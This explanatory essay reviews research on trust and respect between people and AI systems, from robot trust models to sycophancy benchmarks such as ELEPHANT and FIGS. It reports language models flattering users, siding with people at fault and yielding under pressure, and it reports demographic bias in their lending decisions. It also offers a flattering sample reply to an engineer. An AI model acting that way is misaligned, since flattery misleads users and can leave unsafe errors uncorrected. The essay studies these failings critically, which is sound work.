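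Other researchers look for better signals of trust. *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (2026) predicts people's trust preferences from their body language near a moving robot. The aim is to adjust the robot's speed and distance, but the live version still has to be tested. *PPTP* (2025) combines physiological measurements with task performance to estimate trust in block-building tasks modelled on construction work. In *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, Heron (2026) ran a small in-person study of an autonomous talking robot. One version offered help based on its estimate of how the interaction was going, and the other answered only when prompted. Heron concludes that trust grows out of how the interaction unfolds, within limits that depend on whether the person and the robot can communicate at all.

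A language model in a chat window has none of these signals, only the text. In *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?* (2025), a model read a series of conversations between a professor and a prospective PhD student and assessed how far each trusted the other. This shows that a model can discuss trust between two people it reads about, which is easier than judging a user's trust in the model itself. The scenarios were also written to show trust developing, whereas real users seldom say how much they trust a model. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, notes that such records show what users say next but little of their private beliefs or later decisions.

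The assistant often can't observe the decisions that matter most. If the engineer says thanks and asks for the next calculation, that is only weak evidence of trust. Whether she issues the drawings with the assistant's load figure in them would be much stronger evidence, but that usually happens after she has closed the chat. The assistant could ask her how far she trusts it, as Srinivasan and Thomason did, although she is unlikely to put up with a rating scale after every answer. It would be more natural to ask, before a figure goes into the drawings, whether she wants to check the working. Her answer then has consequences, so it is some evidence of her trust.

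## How a machine decides whether to trust a person

The assistant depends on the engineer when it takes her word that the client dropped the partition wall, leaves the site measurements to her, or deletes a file because she told it to. The robot that cleared the table estimated how far a person trusted it, but the assistant has to judge how far the engineer deserves its trust.

*Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics* (Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues, 2026) calls a machine's trust in someone else artificial trust and a person's trust in a machine natural trust. Research on robots that trust people is more recent than research on people who trust robots.

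Most research on how machines decide whether to trust people borrows from a theory of trust between people. In 1995 the management researchers Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another person's actions, and they gave three grounds for it. A person has ability if they have the skills for the task, benevolence if they mean well towards whoever is trusting them, and integrity if they keep to principles that the truster accepts, such as telling the truth.

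The engineer's report could be false for a different reason under each heading. She may have misread the client's email. She may not much care whether the assistant gets the load right. Or she may know that the client is still undecided and say otherwise to meet a deadline. Asking her to reread the email would probably catch a misreading, but it wouldn't catch a lie.

### A loan, a babysitter and a boss

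Lerman and Dover (2025), in *A closer look at how large language models trust humans*, tested whether language models rely on the same three grounds. Five models made more than 43,000 simulated decisions about people described in writing, and about a thousand human participants made decisions for comparison. The five scenarios included lending money to a small business owner, choosing a babysitter, rating a boss and donating to the founder of a nonprofit.

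The main tool was regression, which estimates how much each feature of a person contributes to a decision when the other features stay the same. In simplified form:

decision = a + b₁ · ability + b₂ · benevolence + b₃ · integrity + c · demographics + error

If b₁ were $2,000 (an invented value), an owner one step higher on ability would get a loan $2,000 larger than an otherwise identical owner. The term c gives the effects of age, religion and gender in the same way. If c is not zero for religion, two owners who are equally able, kind and honest get different loans because of their faith.

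In most cases the three grounds strongly predicted the models' decisions, as they did people's. According to TechRadar's *'They are not human'*, a news report on the study, competence and integrity mattered most to both. But the models treated the traits more separately, while people tended to form one overall impression. This could matter for someone who is brilliant and dishonest. A rule that adds up separate scores lets the brilliance make up for the dishonesty, whereas a human lender might refuse the loan because of fraud alone.

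Age, religion and gender also shifted some of the models' decisions, especially in the scenarios about money. Some of these differences might be defensible, since a babysitter's age is a slight indication of experience, but an owner's religion seems irrelevant to whether she will repay a loan. The models also disagreed with each other, and for some of them neither the three grounds nor the demographics predicted much. An applicant's chances could therefore depend on which model a lender bought. A model with a steady bias can also affect more people than a single prejudiced loan officer, because it repeats that bias wherever lenders use it.

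A demographic effect that shows up in the models but not in the people may have been too small to detect in the people, so it doesn't establish that the models are more biased. The study had a thousand participants over five scenarios, or about 200 per scenario. Comparing two groups of 100 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least 0.4 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the usual spread of the answers). Each model made roughly 1,700 decisions per scenario, if the decisions were evenly spread, and comparing one half with the other gives the same chance of detecting a difference of about 0.14 standard deviations. If the standard deviation of the loans were $10,000, the study could reliably find a $1,400 penalty in a model but would often miss a $3,000 penalty among the human participants.

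### Does the model trust anyone?

The model's decisions match the pattern of human trust, but that doesn't show that the model trusts anyone. A bank's scorecard awards points for income and repayment history, so a regression would fit its scores perfectly, yet hardly anyone would say the scorecard trusts the applicant.

Lerman and Dover write of models' "effective trust" in people, and the published version of their paper puts "trust" in quotation marks in its title. Their study suggests that models mimic the structure of human judgement, but more rigidly and with less nuance. In Hebrew University's *The Hidden Logic Behind AI's Judgments of People*, Dover says that the systems model aspects of human reasoning consistently, but that we shouldn't assume they see people as we do. The 1995 definition gives some reason for the quotation marks, because it defines trust as accepting vulnerability,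 and a model that approves an imaginary loan has no money to lose.

A functionalist would reject this requirement, because functionalism defines a mental state by what causes it and what it does, whatever it is made of. Functionalists would therefore describe trust as a state that grows with evidence of someone's reliability, leads to less checking and more delegation, and shrinks after a let-down. On this view, anything with such a state trusts, including a machine. The assistant can also be vulnerable without risking money or hurt feelings, since its task will fail if the engineer is wrong.

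I think the functionalist's definition is right, at least for the functional sense of trust that matters in working together, but the study doesn't show that the models meet it. *A closer look* tested only the step from a description of a person to a decision. The models judged each stranger once and were never told whether the owner repaid the loan, so the study couldn't show whether they would lend less to an owner who had defaulted. It also couldn't show whether a model holds a lasting estimate of the person or just responds to favourable words in the prompt, which is the fourth test for representation.

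### Partners who come back

Repeated games help explain how a machine decides whether to trust a person. In an economic trust game, two players each start with 12 points. The sender passes 0, 4, 8 or 12 points to the receiver, the experimenter triples that amount, and the receiver returns as much as they like. If the sender passes all 12, the receiver holds 48, and returning 24 leaves each player with twice what they started with. But a receiver who cares only about points returns nothing, so a sender who expects this doesn't send any.

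For *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) had three chatbots play this game between November 2023 and January 2024. In single games, the chatbots sent points much as people do. When the same two players met for up to six rounds, the chatbots played less like people, and their reactions to the other player's moves looked random. Telling a chatbot to play as a selfish or an unselfish person changed its play more than switching to another chatbot or another version of the game did.

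That is poor evidence of trust in a partner, because trust should depend mainly on what the partner does. Each chatbot also played both sender and receiver, so it had no real partner and was hardly exposed to being let down. The human figures came from an earlier experiment with 82 women.

Newer models do better on this point. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) gives agents the option of using up resources to check a teammate's work, and measures trust by how much less an agent checks than a copy of the same model with no memory of that teammate. Any difference must come from the teammate's record. The scorecard comparison could not establish that. The more capable models checked a proven teammate roughly 60–85% less than their copies did, while smaller models adjusted little or not at all. After a failure, trust returned more slowly than it had first formed, and failures close together did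 more lasting damage than the same number spread out.

This is close to what the functionalist asked for. But the teammates were AI agents, so it is not yet known whether the same models would treat a person's record the same way.

### When a check is worth its price

Less checking is only good if the partner deserves it and little is at stake. Suppose that asking the engineer for the client's email settles the matter but causes a delay that does 1 unit of harm, while wrongly removing the wall does 100. If p is the probability that she is right, accepting her word does (1 − p) × 100 units of harm on average, so asking is better whenever p is below 0.99. For a mistake that does only 2 units of harm, asking is better only when p is below 0.5. An assistant that is 90% sure she is right in both cases should therefore check the wall but accept her word on the smaller matter. And if the firm's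 rules oblige it to keep the wall in the sum until someone updates the drawings, the email can't change what it does, so asking for it would waste her time.

In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) built a benchmark for this kind of reasoning with 324 scenarios. Each scenario has three consecutive decisions about whether to rely on an imperfect partner, check the partner's work, help, or take over. The instructions state how the partner behaves and list all the costs, so Chu and Huang could calculate the choice with the lowest expected cost at every step, accounting for the value of what each choice reveals for later decisions. They also wrote 36 pairs of histories that differ in the evidence about the partner or in how that evidence came about. A model passes a pair only if it chooses correctly in both histories.

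| Model | Decisions correct | All three decisions correct | Both histories correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.0% | 96.9% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.2% | 81.5% | 97.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 91.0% | 74.7% | 80.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.1% | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.0% | 62.3% | 86.1% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 81.0% | 56.5% | 80.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 58.3% | 83.3% |

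The most common mistake in the checking tasks was buying tests that were not worth their cost. In 32 scenarios the best choice was to skip testing, yet Claude Sonnet 5 tested in 29 of them and Gemini in 26. For example, six of the seven models bought a test of a junior contributor that cost 0.30 but reduced later losses by only 0.046 on average. Across all models, 61 of the 108 unnecessary tests could not have improved the next decision, whatever their result.

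Some models responded to the evidence but still chose poorly. In one pair of histories, the cheapest policy was to keep a basic contract after the partner succeeded and switch to one with performance incentives after a failure. Gemini and Sonnet chose the incentives after a success and a full guarantee after a failure. They were right to choose more protection after a failure, but they chose too much in both cases. A test that only checked whether behaviour changes with the evidence would have missed this error.

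In 24 of the scenarios, Chu and Huang also gave the models the exact probabilities that the evidence supported. This fixed some errors and caused new ones, so part of the difficulty is using an estimate of a partner rather than forming it. Sol's near-perfect score shows that a current model can do both when given explicit rules. However, the partners were simulated, and an assistant working with real people isn't told how often a particular engineer misreads emails.

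### Robots that keep a score

Robot designers have mostly written by hand the rules a robot uses to estimate how trustworthy a person is. Vinanzi and colleagues give the example of a robot that helps someone set a table and learns that the person often drops dishes. The robot offers to carry the dishes and suggests that the person fetch the cutlery, because it distrusts the person only with carrying dishes.

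Centeio Jorge, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2025), in *How Should Your Artificial Teammate Tell You How Much It Trusts You?*, built a scoring system of this kind for a simulated rescue mission. A person and a robot have ten minutes to find six victims and clear the obstacles in their way. For each type of task the robot adds two beliefs:

trust = belief that the person can do it + belief that the person will do it

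Both beliefs start at 0, and total trust stays between −1 and 1. Each event moves a belief up or down by 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4, depending on how important the task is. The belief about willingness also includes an adjustment for preference, which assumes that people like easier tasks. A separate confidence score rises when several observations agree. The robot relies on the person for a task only if trust and confidence both exceed set thresholds, so a single lucky success is not enough.

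Leaving preference aside, suppose the person first reports a critically injured victim who isn't there. The robot subtracts 0.4 from each belief, and trust falls from 0 to −0.8. Four good acts, each adding 0.1 to both beliefs, would bring it back to 0. In its message, the robot accuses the person of lying. But the person may have clicked the wrong button or misread the map, and an honest mistake is evidence about ability, not about willingness or integrity. Because the rule lowers both beliefs together, the robot can't tell whether its partner is careless and needs help or is deceitful and needs watching.

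The experiment with 120 people tested the effect of revealing the robot's score. On a five-point scale, people's trust in the robot averaged 3.66 when it hid the score and between 4.09 and 4.24 in the four versions that explained it. The largest gain was about 1.2 standard deviations, a big effect. Showing the score as a bar chart without reasons made no significant difference to trust. In three of the five versions that revealed the score, the robot's estimate of the person's competence also ended higher, at 0.80 to 0.82 compared with 0.66, perhaps because people used the feedback as a guide to what the robot required.

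We can learn little about distrust from these results, because the robot's scores were high throughout and most people were told that it rated them well. Most participants were also young and had a background in computer science. A different student built each version. No group worked with a robot that kept no score, so the study can't show that keeping one made the teams better at rescuing people.

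A deeper problem is that people's behaviour depends on more than their character. In *How Should an AI Trust its Human Teammates?*, Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman found in an experiment with 54 people that signs of ability, benevolence and integrity matter, but that strategy and how people weigh costs against benefits matter more. Someone who walks past an obstacle may be able and well-meaning but have seen a victim closer by. In *Modelling Artificial Trust for Effective Human-AI Teamwork*, Centeio Jorge (2026) suggests asking people directly what they can do and are willing to do. In one of her studies, people wanted a robot to consider their preferences in routine work but to put efficiency first in an emergency.

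She also warns that machines with the power to distrust people could harm them or undermine their autonomy. This could happen when mistaken distrust goes uncorrected. Chu and Huang point out that delegating work reveals a partner's strengths and taking it over conceals them. Once the robot carries all the dishes, it can't observe that the person has stopped dropping them. A lender whose model turns down an applicant because of her religion never finds out that she would have repaid. Mistaken distrust can therefore last indefinitely, whereas mistaken trust tends to be corrected when the partner fails and the machine detects it. To test its distrust, the robot could occasionally hand over a plastic plate, which would do little harm if it fell, and the assistant could let the engineer's figure stand on a minor item and compare it with the drawings later.

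## Respect and how it differs from flattery

How much an assistant trusts an engineer does not determine how it should treat her. If it distrusts her load figure, it still has to answer her, and it may owe her its reasons even if it is certain she is wrong. It could also be certain she is right and still treat her as a nuisance.

In *Two Kinds of Respect* (1977), the philosopher Stephen Darwall distinguished recognition respect from appraisal respect. Recognition respect means giving some fact its proper weight when deciding how to act. People can have it for a law or for somebody's feelings. Having it for a person means giving proper weight to the fact that they are a person. Appraisal respect means thinking well of someone for their character or for how they conduct themselves in some pursuit. Skill alone doesn't quite earn it on Darwall's account, so a superb tennis player who heckles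 opponents and disputes every close call may not win the respect of other players.

Appraisal respect requires an estimate of merit. To respect a colleague's judgement in this sense, you need some idea of how good it is, and you can be wrong about that. Recognition respect for persons requires no such estimate, because a careless engineer is as much a person as a careful one.

Appraisal respect requires a machine to store an assessment of a person's merit in its partner model. Recognition respect can instead be a policy that is the same for everyone, such as giving reasons for a correction, answering the points a person makes and leaving them the decisions that are theirs. The assistant still needs to know what point the engineer made in order to answer it, but it doesn't need to know how good an engineer she is.

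So an experimenter could test for each kind of respect by giving the assistant the same faulty sheet from an engineer with an excellent record and from one with a poor record. If the assistant has appraisal respect, its responses should differ in some way, such as by taking an unexplained "the figure stands" more seriously from the engineer with the better record. If it has recognition respect, it should warn both engineers about the wall with the same reasons and the same civility.

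Flattery imitates appraisal respect, because the flatterer praises someone's work without having judged it to be good. If an assistant calls every calculation an engineer makes careful, she learns nothing about her work from the praise, even on the days when her work is careful. Flattery usually falls short of recognition respect too, because the flatterer chooses what to tell her based on how she will react rather than what she needs to know.

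### What a respectful machine has to do

A system can be fair and safe and still exploit or coerce the people who use it. For this reason, *Respect as a Lens for the Design of AI Systems* (Seymour, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2022) proposes respect as a further goal for designers. The paper focuses mainly on recognition respect and draws on Immanuel Kant's duty to treat people as ends in themselves and not only as means to others' purposes. It adds the philosopher Robin Dillon's idea of care respect, which responds to a particular person's needs, because critics object that Kant's version reduces people to abstract bearers of reason.

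These two ideas can conflict, because the machine should not interfere under Kant's but should help under Dillon's. Seymour and colleagues describe a test from sociology that deals with some of these conflicts. Under this test, an act is respectful, and not merely polite, if it leaves the other person room to act skilfully for themselves. Guiding a visually impaired person across a room is considerate, but doing it without asking takes the decision away from them. By the same test, an assistant that quietly corrects the engineer's spreadsheet is helpful but disrespectful.

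Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery (2024), in *Should agentic conversational AI change how we think about ethics?*, propose that a machine should treat people in ways that affirm their need to feel autonomous, competent and socially valued. They cite psychological research on motivation for these three needs. Developers commonly aim to make language models helpful, honest and harmless, and check this mostly by looking at the content of the output. But the same sentence can be fine in one situation and insulting in another. For example, "You took 0 steps today! Well done!" can be insulting even though it contains no offensive words. The harms they list include unnecessary help, which can be condescending, and flattery or pity that seems patronising. They also include harms that build up over time, as when a system keeps repeating a mistake.

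The word "feel" creates a difficulty, because skilful flattery also makes people feel competent and valued. Alberts and colleagues would reject crude flattery, which people notice and find patronising, but someone who doesn't notice flattery won't object to it. If the engineer's feelings are the standard, an assistant that convincingly praises her wrong figure meets it. The proposal seems to need a further condition, that whatever makes her feel competent should also help her to be right, or at least not make that harder.

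### Can a machine respect anyone?

An obvious objection is that respect is regard for a person, and a machine to which nothing matters has no regard for anyone. It can produce the sentences a respectful person would, but so can a flatterer, and we don't say that a flatterer respects us.

Alberts and colleagues reply that how people feel treated matters morally whether or not the machine can intend offence. In earlier research, people called self-checkout machines rude for shaming them in public when they failed to scan something properly, although they knew that neither the machine nor its designer necessarily meant any offence. This is a good reason to design machines carefully, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a perfect imitation of respect would affect people the same way real respect does.

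Seymour and colleagues look instead at what a designed object does. They cite Langdon Winner's account of the low bridges that the planner Robert Moses built in New York, which kept buses, and so people without cars, out of certain places. Later scholars have disputed that history. If it is true, Moses's contempt for those people was built into the bridges, which have no attitudes of their own. An assistant that always leaves the final decision to the user might likewise express its designers' respect for users. But this account applies only to behavior the designers foresaw, and a language model constantly writes new replies to people they never thought about.

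Darwall defines recognition respect by how much weight something gets in a decision, and a machine's decisions can give weight to things. If an assistant gives an engineer its reasons when leaving them out would please her more, then her standing as someone entitled to reasons is affecting what it does. A system that only copies respectful phrases would probably leave the reasons out. Kant would still object that the machine doesn't act out of respect, since it has no grasp of why persons matter, and nothing in a functional account can satisfy him. His objection is a serious one against an assistant that writes "I respect your judgement", but much less so against one that keeps an unwelcome warning in its reply and explains it.

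### Face

Researchers have mostly measured respect by looking at how people speak, and most of them start from the idea of face. The sociologist Erving Goffman used the word in 1955 for the self-image that a person claims in front of others and wants them to uphold. Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's 1987 book *Politeness* bases a theory of politeness on this idea and divides face into two wants: positive face, the wish for approval, and negative face, the wish not to be imposed on. Telling an engineer that her total is too low threatens her positive face, because it suggests that she made a mistake. Telling her to redo it threatens her negative face as well.

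Brown and Levinson estimated how serious a threat is by adding three quantities:

W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between the two people, P is the power that the listener has over the speaker, and R is how large an imposition the act is in their culture. The larger W is, the more a speaker will do to soften the act. They ranked the options from the bluntest to the most cautious, and all of them are open to the assistant:

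- It can say it outright: "The total leaves out the wall."
- It can attend to positive face: "We've nearly got this sheet right, and the wall is all that's missing."
- It can attend to negative face: "Sorry to come back to this, but could the wall be missing?"
- It can hint: "Partition walls are easy to overlook."
- It can say nothing.

The last option protects her face completely but leaves the beam carrying more than the sheet allows for. Someone who tried only to protect face would never correct anybody. Face theory describes how people soften threats to face, but not how much softening is right.

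Voigt and colleagues used ideas from this theory in *Language from police body camera footage shows racial disparities in officer respect* (2017). They asked people to rate how respectful police officers in Oakland, California, were in 414 utterances to drivers. The raters also read what the driver had said just before, but did not know the driver's race. The researchers then trained a statistical model to predict the ratings from features of the language. Apologies, thanks, reassurance and formal titles raised the score, and features such as calling the driver by first name lowered it. They applied the model to 36,738 utterances from 981 traffic stops. White drivers were 57% more likely to hear the most respectful utterances, and Black drivers were 61% more likely to hear the least respectful. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for the officer's race, the seriousness of the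 offence, the location of the stop and how it ended.

An officer at a traffic stop knows almost nothing about the driver's merits, so this is probably mostly a gap in recognition respect. No single stop could have revealed it, since a brusque officer may just be tired. A researcher could test an assistant the same way, by sending it identical spreadsheets under different names and comparing the wording of thousands of replies.

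But the score would be a poor target for a designer. It measures how respectful words sound, and more thanks and reassurance generally raise it, so a flattering assistant would probably score very well.

### A robot that avoids contradicting its partner

Jeong and Hoffman (2020), in *Face-work for Human-Agent Joint Decision-Making*, make face a factor in how a machine chooses its actions. Face-work is Goffman's term for what people do to protect their own face or someone else's. In the task, a person and a simulated robot arm are given a scenario in which they are stranded in a desert and must agree on a ranking of the five most useful of eight items. The person first makes a private list. The two then take turns moving items on a shared board, and either can undo the other's moves. The robot gives a reason for each of its moves.

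For every possible move, the robot calculates

(C − D) × F

C is the number of pairs of items that would be in the same order on the board as on the robot's own list. D is how far the items would be from their places on that list. C − D therefore measures how good the resulting ranking is by the robot's own list, while F measures how well the move treats the person. F is 2 if the move puts an item where both the robot and the person had it on their own lists, 0 if it reverses something the person did last turn or repeats one of the robot's earlier moves, and 1 otherwise. The robot also phrases its requests as questions, such as "Could we make the knife more important?"

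Suppose the person has just moved the knife from first place to third, and the robot wants it first. With invented values, C − D is 10 for moving the knife back to first, 8 for moving it to second, and 6 for putting the mirror fourth, where both of them had it. Multiplying by F gives 0, 8 and 12, so the robot places the mirror and may suggest second place for the knife later. Jeong and Hoffman point out that this can look like a compromise, although nobody programmed the robot to compromise.

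As written, the formula can favour the wrong move when C − D is negative. If D is the sum of the differences in rank, C − D is negative for every possible first move on an empty board. The robot's best opening is to put its favourite item first, which scores 7 − 10 = −3. If the person also wanted that item first, F doubles the score to −6, so the robot does better by avoiding agreement and putting the item second, which scores 7 − 11 = −4. A forbidden reversal scores 0, which is better than any negative score. Adding a large enough constant to C − D would correct this.

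In their paper, Jeong and Hoffman give a plan for testing the robot on people but no results, so they don't show that the robot's manners help. They do cite earlier findings that people saw robots as more considerate when the robots hedged their advice, and felt more positive about a robot when its disagreements came from a separate box instead of its own body.

The robot's politeness is a form of recognition respect, since F contains no estimate of the person's desert survival skills. It is a crude form because F also ignores what is at stake. The robot avoids reversing the person's last move whether the item is a mirror or the only water. It can usually compromise on an item's place in a ranking, but no compromise is possible on whether the engineer's beam carries a wall, since allowing for half a wall would be wrong either way. Jeong and Hoffman acknowledge that they treat threats to face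 as all or nothing and only avoid them.

### Counting too much face-saving

Language models are more likely to make the opposite mistake from the police officers and protect face too much. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, call this social sycophancy. Earlier tests of sycophancy checked whether a model would agree with a false statement, such as that Nice is the capital of France, so they miss cases where the user doesn't state a belief explicitly. For example, someone who asks whether they were wrong to pretend to their girlfriend that they were broke is hoping for a particular answer, but that answer can't be checked against a known fact.

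Cheng and colleagues measure four behaviours. Validation and moral sycophancy protect positive face, and indirectness and framing protect negative face.

| Measure | What counts | Language models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | Affirming the user's feelings or point of view | 72% | 22% |
| Indirectness | Hedging or vague suggestions in place of clear guidance | 84% | 21% |
| Framing | Accepting the user's assumptions without question | 88% | 60% |
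| Moral | Telling both sides of the same conflict that they are not at fault | 48% of pairs | not measured |

The first three rows come from 3,027 open questions asking for advice, and all the model figures are averages over 11 models. Another language model, GPT-4o, read each reply and marked each behaviour as present or absent. Its marks matched the majority view of three human annotators at least 83% of the time. The score for a behaviour is

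S = average over all questions of (model's mark − human's mark)

so a model that validates people exactly as often as human advisers do scores 0. On validation, the models' average is 0.72 − 0.22 = 0.50.

Validating someone who asks how to make friends may do no harm, so Cheng and colleagues also tested cases where agreement is more suspect. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly, choosing posts where the consensus was that the poster had. The models protected the poster's face 46 percentage points more often than the human commenters did. The researchers also gave the models 3,777 statements that rested on doubtful assumptions, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me", and the models left the assumption unchallenged 86% of the time.

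For the moral measure, Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 posts where the Reddit forum had sided with the poster, and had GPT-4o rewrite each one from the other party's point of view. The model under test could answer only that the writer was at fault or not at fault. In 48% of pairs, it answered "not at fault" for both versions. This is the strongest of the four measures because it doesn't depend on the forum's moral views. A model that disagreed with the forum every time could still side with the same party whichever one was writing. However, a model may sincerely judge that neither party did much wrong, and with only two answers available it would have to answer "not at fault" both times.

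The models in that study are old, but newer ones are still sycophantic. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, ran the two Reddit tests on newer models, sending each question through both the interface that software developers use and the ordinary chat website. Across the four measures combined, ChatGPT was sycophantic in 63.6% of cases through the developers' interface and 81.6% on the website. For Claude the figures were 45.4% and 63.8%, and for Gemini 47.1% and 57.4%. DeepSeek's rate was lower on the website, at 60.5% against 68.3%, mostly because it cleared both sides of a conflict much less often there (43.0% against 82.3%). Researchers nearly always test through the developers' interface, so for many products they may be underestimating how much sycophancy ordinary users encounter.

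Klem and Peters accept that some of the measures may overcount, since validation can be ordinary empathy and indirectness can be ordinary politeness. Cheng and colleagues also say that what is appropriate depends on context. The framing measure is the least reliable. *Sweet Talkers* (Choi, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compared automated marks with human ones on relationship advice and found that the automated rate for framing was up to 50 percentage points too high.

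### When warmth counts as flattery

A more serious criticism, made in *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), is that ELEPHANT's validation measure records whether a reply acknowledged the user's feelings, but not whether it went on to tell the truth.

To show this, they took 50 questions from ELEPHANT and had a model write two replies to each. Both replies opened with the same warm sentence and used the same reasoning, but one reached the conclusion the facts supported and the other sided with the user. The validation measure flagged 100% of the honest replies and 96% of the flattering ones. The judge Pulipaka and colleagues had built, also a language model, flagged none of the honest replies and 96% of the flattering ones.

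They then varied the style. The percentages below show how often each measure flagged the replies:

| Style of reply | Validation | Indirectness | Framing | FIGS judge, sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and correct | 94% | 10% | 70% | 6% |
| Cold and correct | 8% | 0% | 76% | 10% |
| Correct, phrased as suggestions | 52% | 100% | 84% | 0% |
| Flattering | 100% | 16% | 96% | 82% |

The validation measure tracks warmth and the indirectness measure tracks hedging, whether or not the reply is correct. In the earlier comparison, the framing measure separated honest from flattering replies fairly well, and flagged only 10% of the warm, correct replies. Here it flagged 70% of warm, correct replies to the same questions, so it seems to depend heavily on details of wording.

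If a sycophancy measure penalizes all warmth, a model can score well by showing none. Pulipaka and colleagues tested this on 200 questions where some acknowledgement would be natural. They told the model to leave out sympathy, give only orders and attack the user's assumptions wherever it could. When one person wrote that they lose their temper with people who are slow to understand simple ideas, and asked how to become more patient, the reply began, "Stop treating your comprehension speed as the standard for everyone else." ELEPHANT's measures flagged 2.5% of the replies for validation, none for indirectness and 19% for framing. The FIGS judge also found little sycophancy (6.5%), but it failed 56.5% of the replies for how they treated the person.

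The criticism is right about the individual measures but somewhat unfair to ELEPHANT as a whole. ELEPHANT scores a model by how much its behavior differs from people's. On open advice questions, people validated the asker 22% of the time and accepted the asker's framing 60% of the time. The cold replies therefore score well below zero, and a developer ought to notice that something is wrong, unless they read lower scores as better. The experiment also left out the moral measure, which a warm tone can't trigger. Pulipaka and colleagues don't claim that ELEPHANT misdetects the features it measures or ranks models wrongly.

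Their benchmark scores whether the model's judgements follow the evidence, which includes holding a position under pressure and keeping praise in proportion. It separately scores whether the model acknowledges what the user shared, represents it accurately and leaves the user's choices to the user. This comes close to Darwall's distinction. A model gets appraisal respect right when it praises only what deserves praise. It shows recognition respect when it answers what the person said and leaves them their decisions, whatever it thinks of their work.

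The benchmark has 500 scenarios in which a simulated user writes five messages and presses for a favourable answer. Without special instructions, the eight models gave in or flattered the user in 26% (Grok 4.6) to 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the relevant scenarios. Of the failures that the judge cited, 94% came after the first reply, so a test that stops there would miss most of them. Only Grok was often cold. It failed on acknowledgement in 26% of the scenarios, while the other models each failed in 5.5% or fewer.

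Pulipaka and colleagues then told the models to put accuracy first:

| Model | Sycophancy before | Sycophancy after | Failure to acknowledge before | Failure to acknowledge after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 7.4% | 5.5% | 41.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4% | 3.1% | 0.9% | 15.5% |

The other six models moved in the same direction on both counts. Pulipaka and colleagues call the result the paternalism trap because the models got their facts right but ignored or dismissed what the person had told them.

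A third set of instructions asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth. With these, Gemini's sycophancy fell to 24.9% and Astra's to 8.2%, and neither model became colder than it was at the start. So warmth and honesty conflict less than the accuracy-only results suggest, though asking for both still left more sycophancy than asking for accuracy alone. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote these instructions with their own scoring rules in mind, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere. The scoring is also partly subjective, since human raters agreed with each other only moderately well, and the judge agreed with them about as well.

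### Respecting someone enough to contradict them

Even honest and considerate disagreement may not change anyone's mind. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* carries the University of Michigan's account of an experiment in which Atakan Atamer, Olivia Pinto and colleagues gave each of 482 American adults one of three dilemmas, such as whether to forgive a partner who had cheated. People made a choice, said how strongly they believed in it, and then read a chatbot's reply that either supported or challenged their reasoning. Support made them more confident, but a challenge did not significantly lower their confidence. Those who read a challenge were more likely to see the chatbot as machine-like and bad at understanding emotions, and they were less interested in using it for such conversations again.

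These people may not have been wrong to keep their views when challenged, since the dilemmas had no correct answers and a stranger's opinion about forgiving your partner is weak evidence. The lack of a significant drop also doesn't prove that the challenge had no effect. It is more worrying that people updated only when the chatbot agreed with them, because its agreement was no better as evidence than its disagreement.

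A related experiment by the team behind ELEPHANT, published in *Science* in March 2026, supports the same conclusion. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, advice from a sycophantic chatbot left people more convinced that they were right and less likely to apologise. Live Science's *AI for breakup texts?* adds that people found sycophantic replies more trustworthy. Cheng and colleagues also found that the human preference datasets developers use in training reward social sycophancy. An assistant that learned how to treat people from their approval would therefore tend to learn flattery. Researchers can reduce sycophancy by steering a model, but they still have to decide how much agreement is right.

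An assistant that tries to respect its partner should be careful about agreeing. Developers worry about when a model should push back, but if "you're right" reliably makes people more confident, the assistant also needs a good reason to say it. When the engineer insists on her figure and the assistant has seen no new evidence, it can accept that the decision is hers without saying that she is correct.

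Another is for the assistant to include something she can check when it contradicts her. The chatbot in the Michigan dilemmas could offer only its reasoning, but the assistant can point to a drawing with a wall on it, which she can open whatever she thinks of machines. It is not yet known whether this would overcome the pattern in the experiment, since no participant saw a fact that settled the question.

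Respect also limits what the assistant should aim for. If its goal were to lower her confidence, it would have a reason to exaggerate the danger or wear her down. Giving her standing due weight means helping her judge well, even if she ends up disagreeing with the assistant.

### Three replies to the engineer

The engineer has written, "No, the figure stands." The assistant still sees a partition wall on the drawings that the spreadsheet leaves out, and it doesn't know why she is refusing. Here is a flattering reply:

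"You're right, and I should have trusted your eye for this. The figure stands. It's a really careful piece of work."

A curt one:

"The figure is wrong. It omits the partition wall. Add the wall and recalculate."

And a respectful one:

"The drawings still show a partition wall on this beam, but the total doesn't include it. Has the wall been dropped? If so, the total is fine and the drawings need updating. If not, the beam will carry more than the sheet allows for. I can give you the total both ways."

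In the flattering reply, the assistant states a judgement it never made. Her four words didn't make the figure any more likely to be careful work, and the assistant had evidence that it wasn't. The assistant also leaves out the one fact she would need if she were mistaken, and going by the Michigan result, the reply probably makes her more confident than before.

Of the two, the curt reply is much better for anyone under the beam because it contains the warning. It would probably score better than the respectful reply on ELEPHANT's measures, because it rejects her premise without validating or hedging. But it claims more than the assistant knows. The client may have dropped the wall, and the reply leaves no room for her to say so. It assumes that if she disagrees, she must have overlooked something, and that assumption matters more than its coldness.

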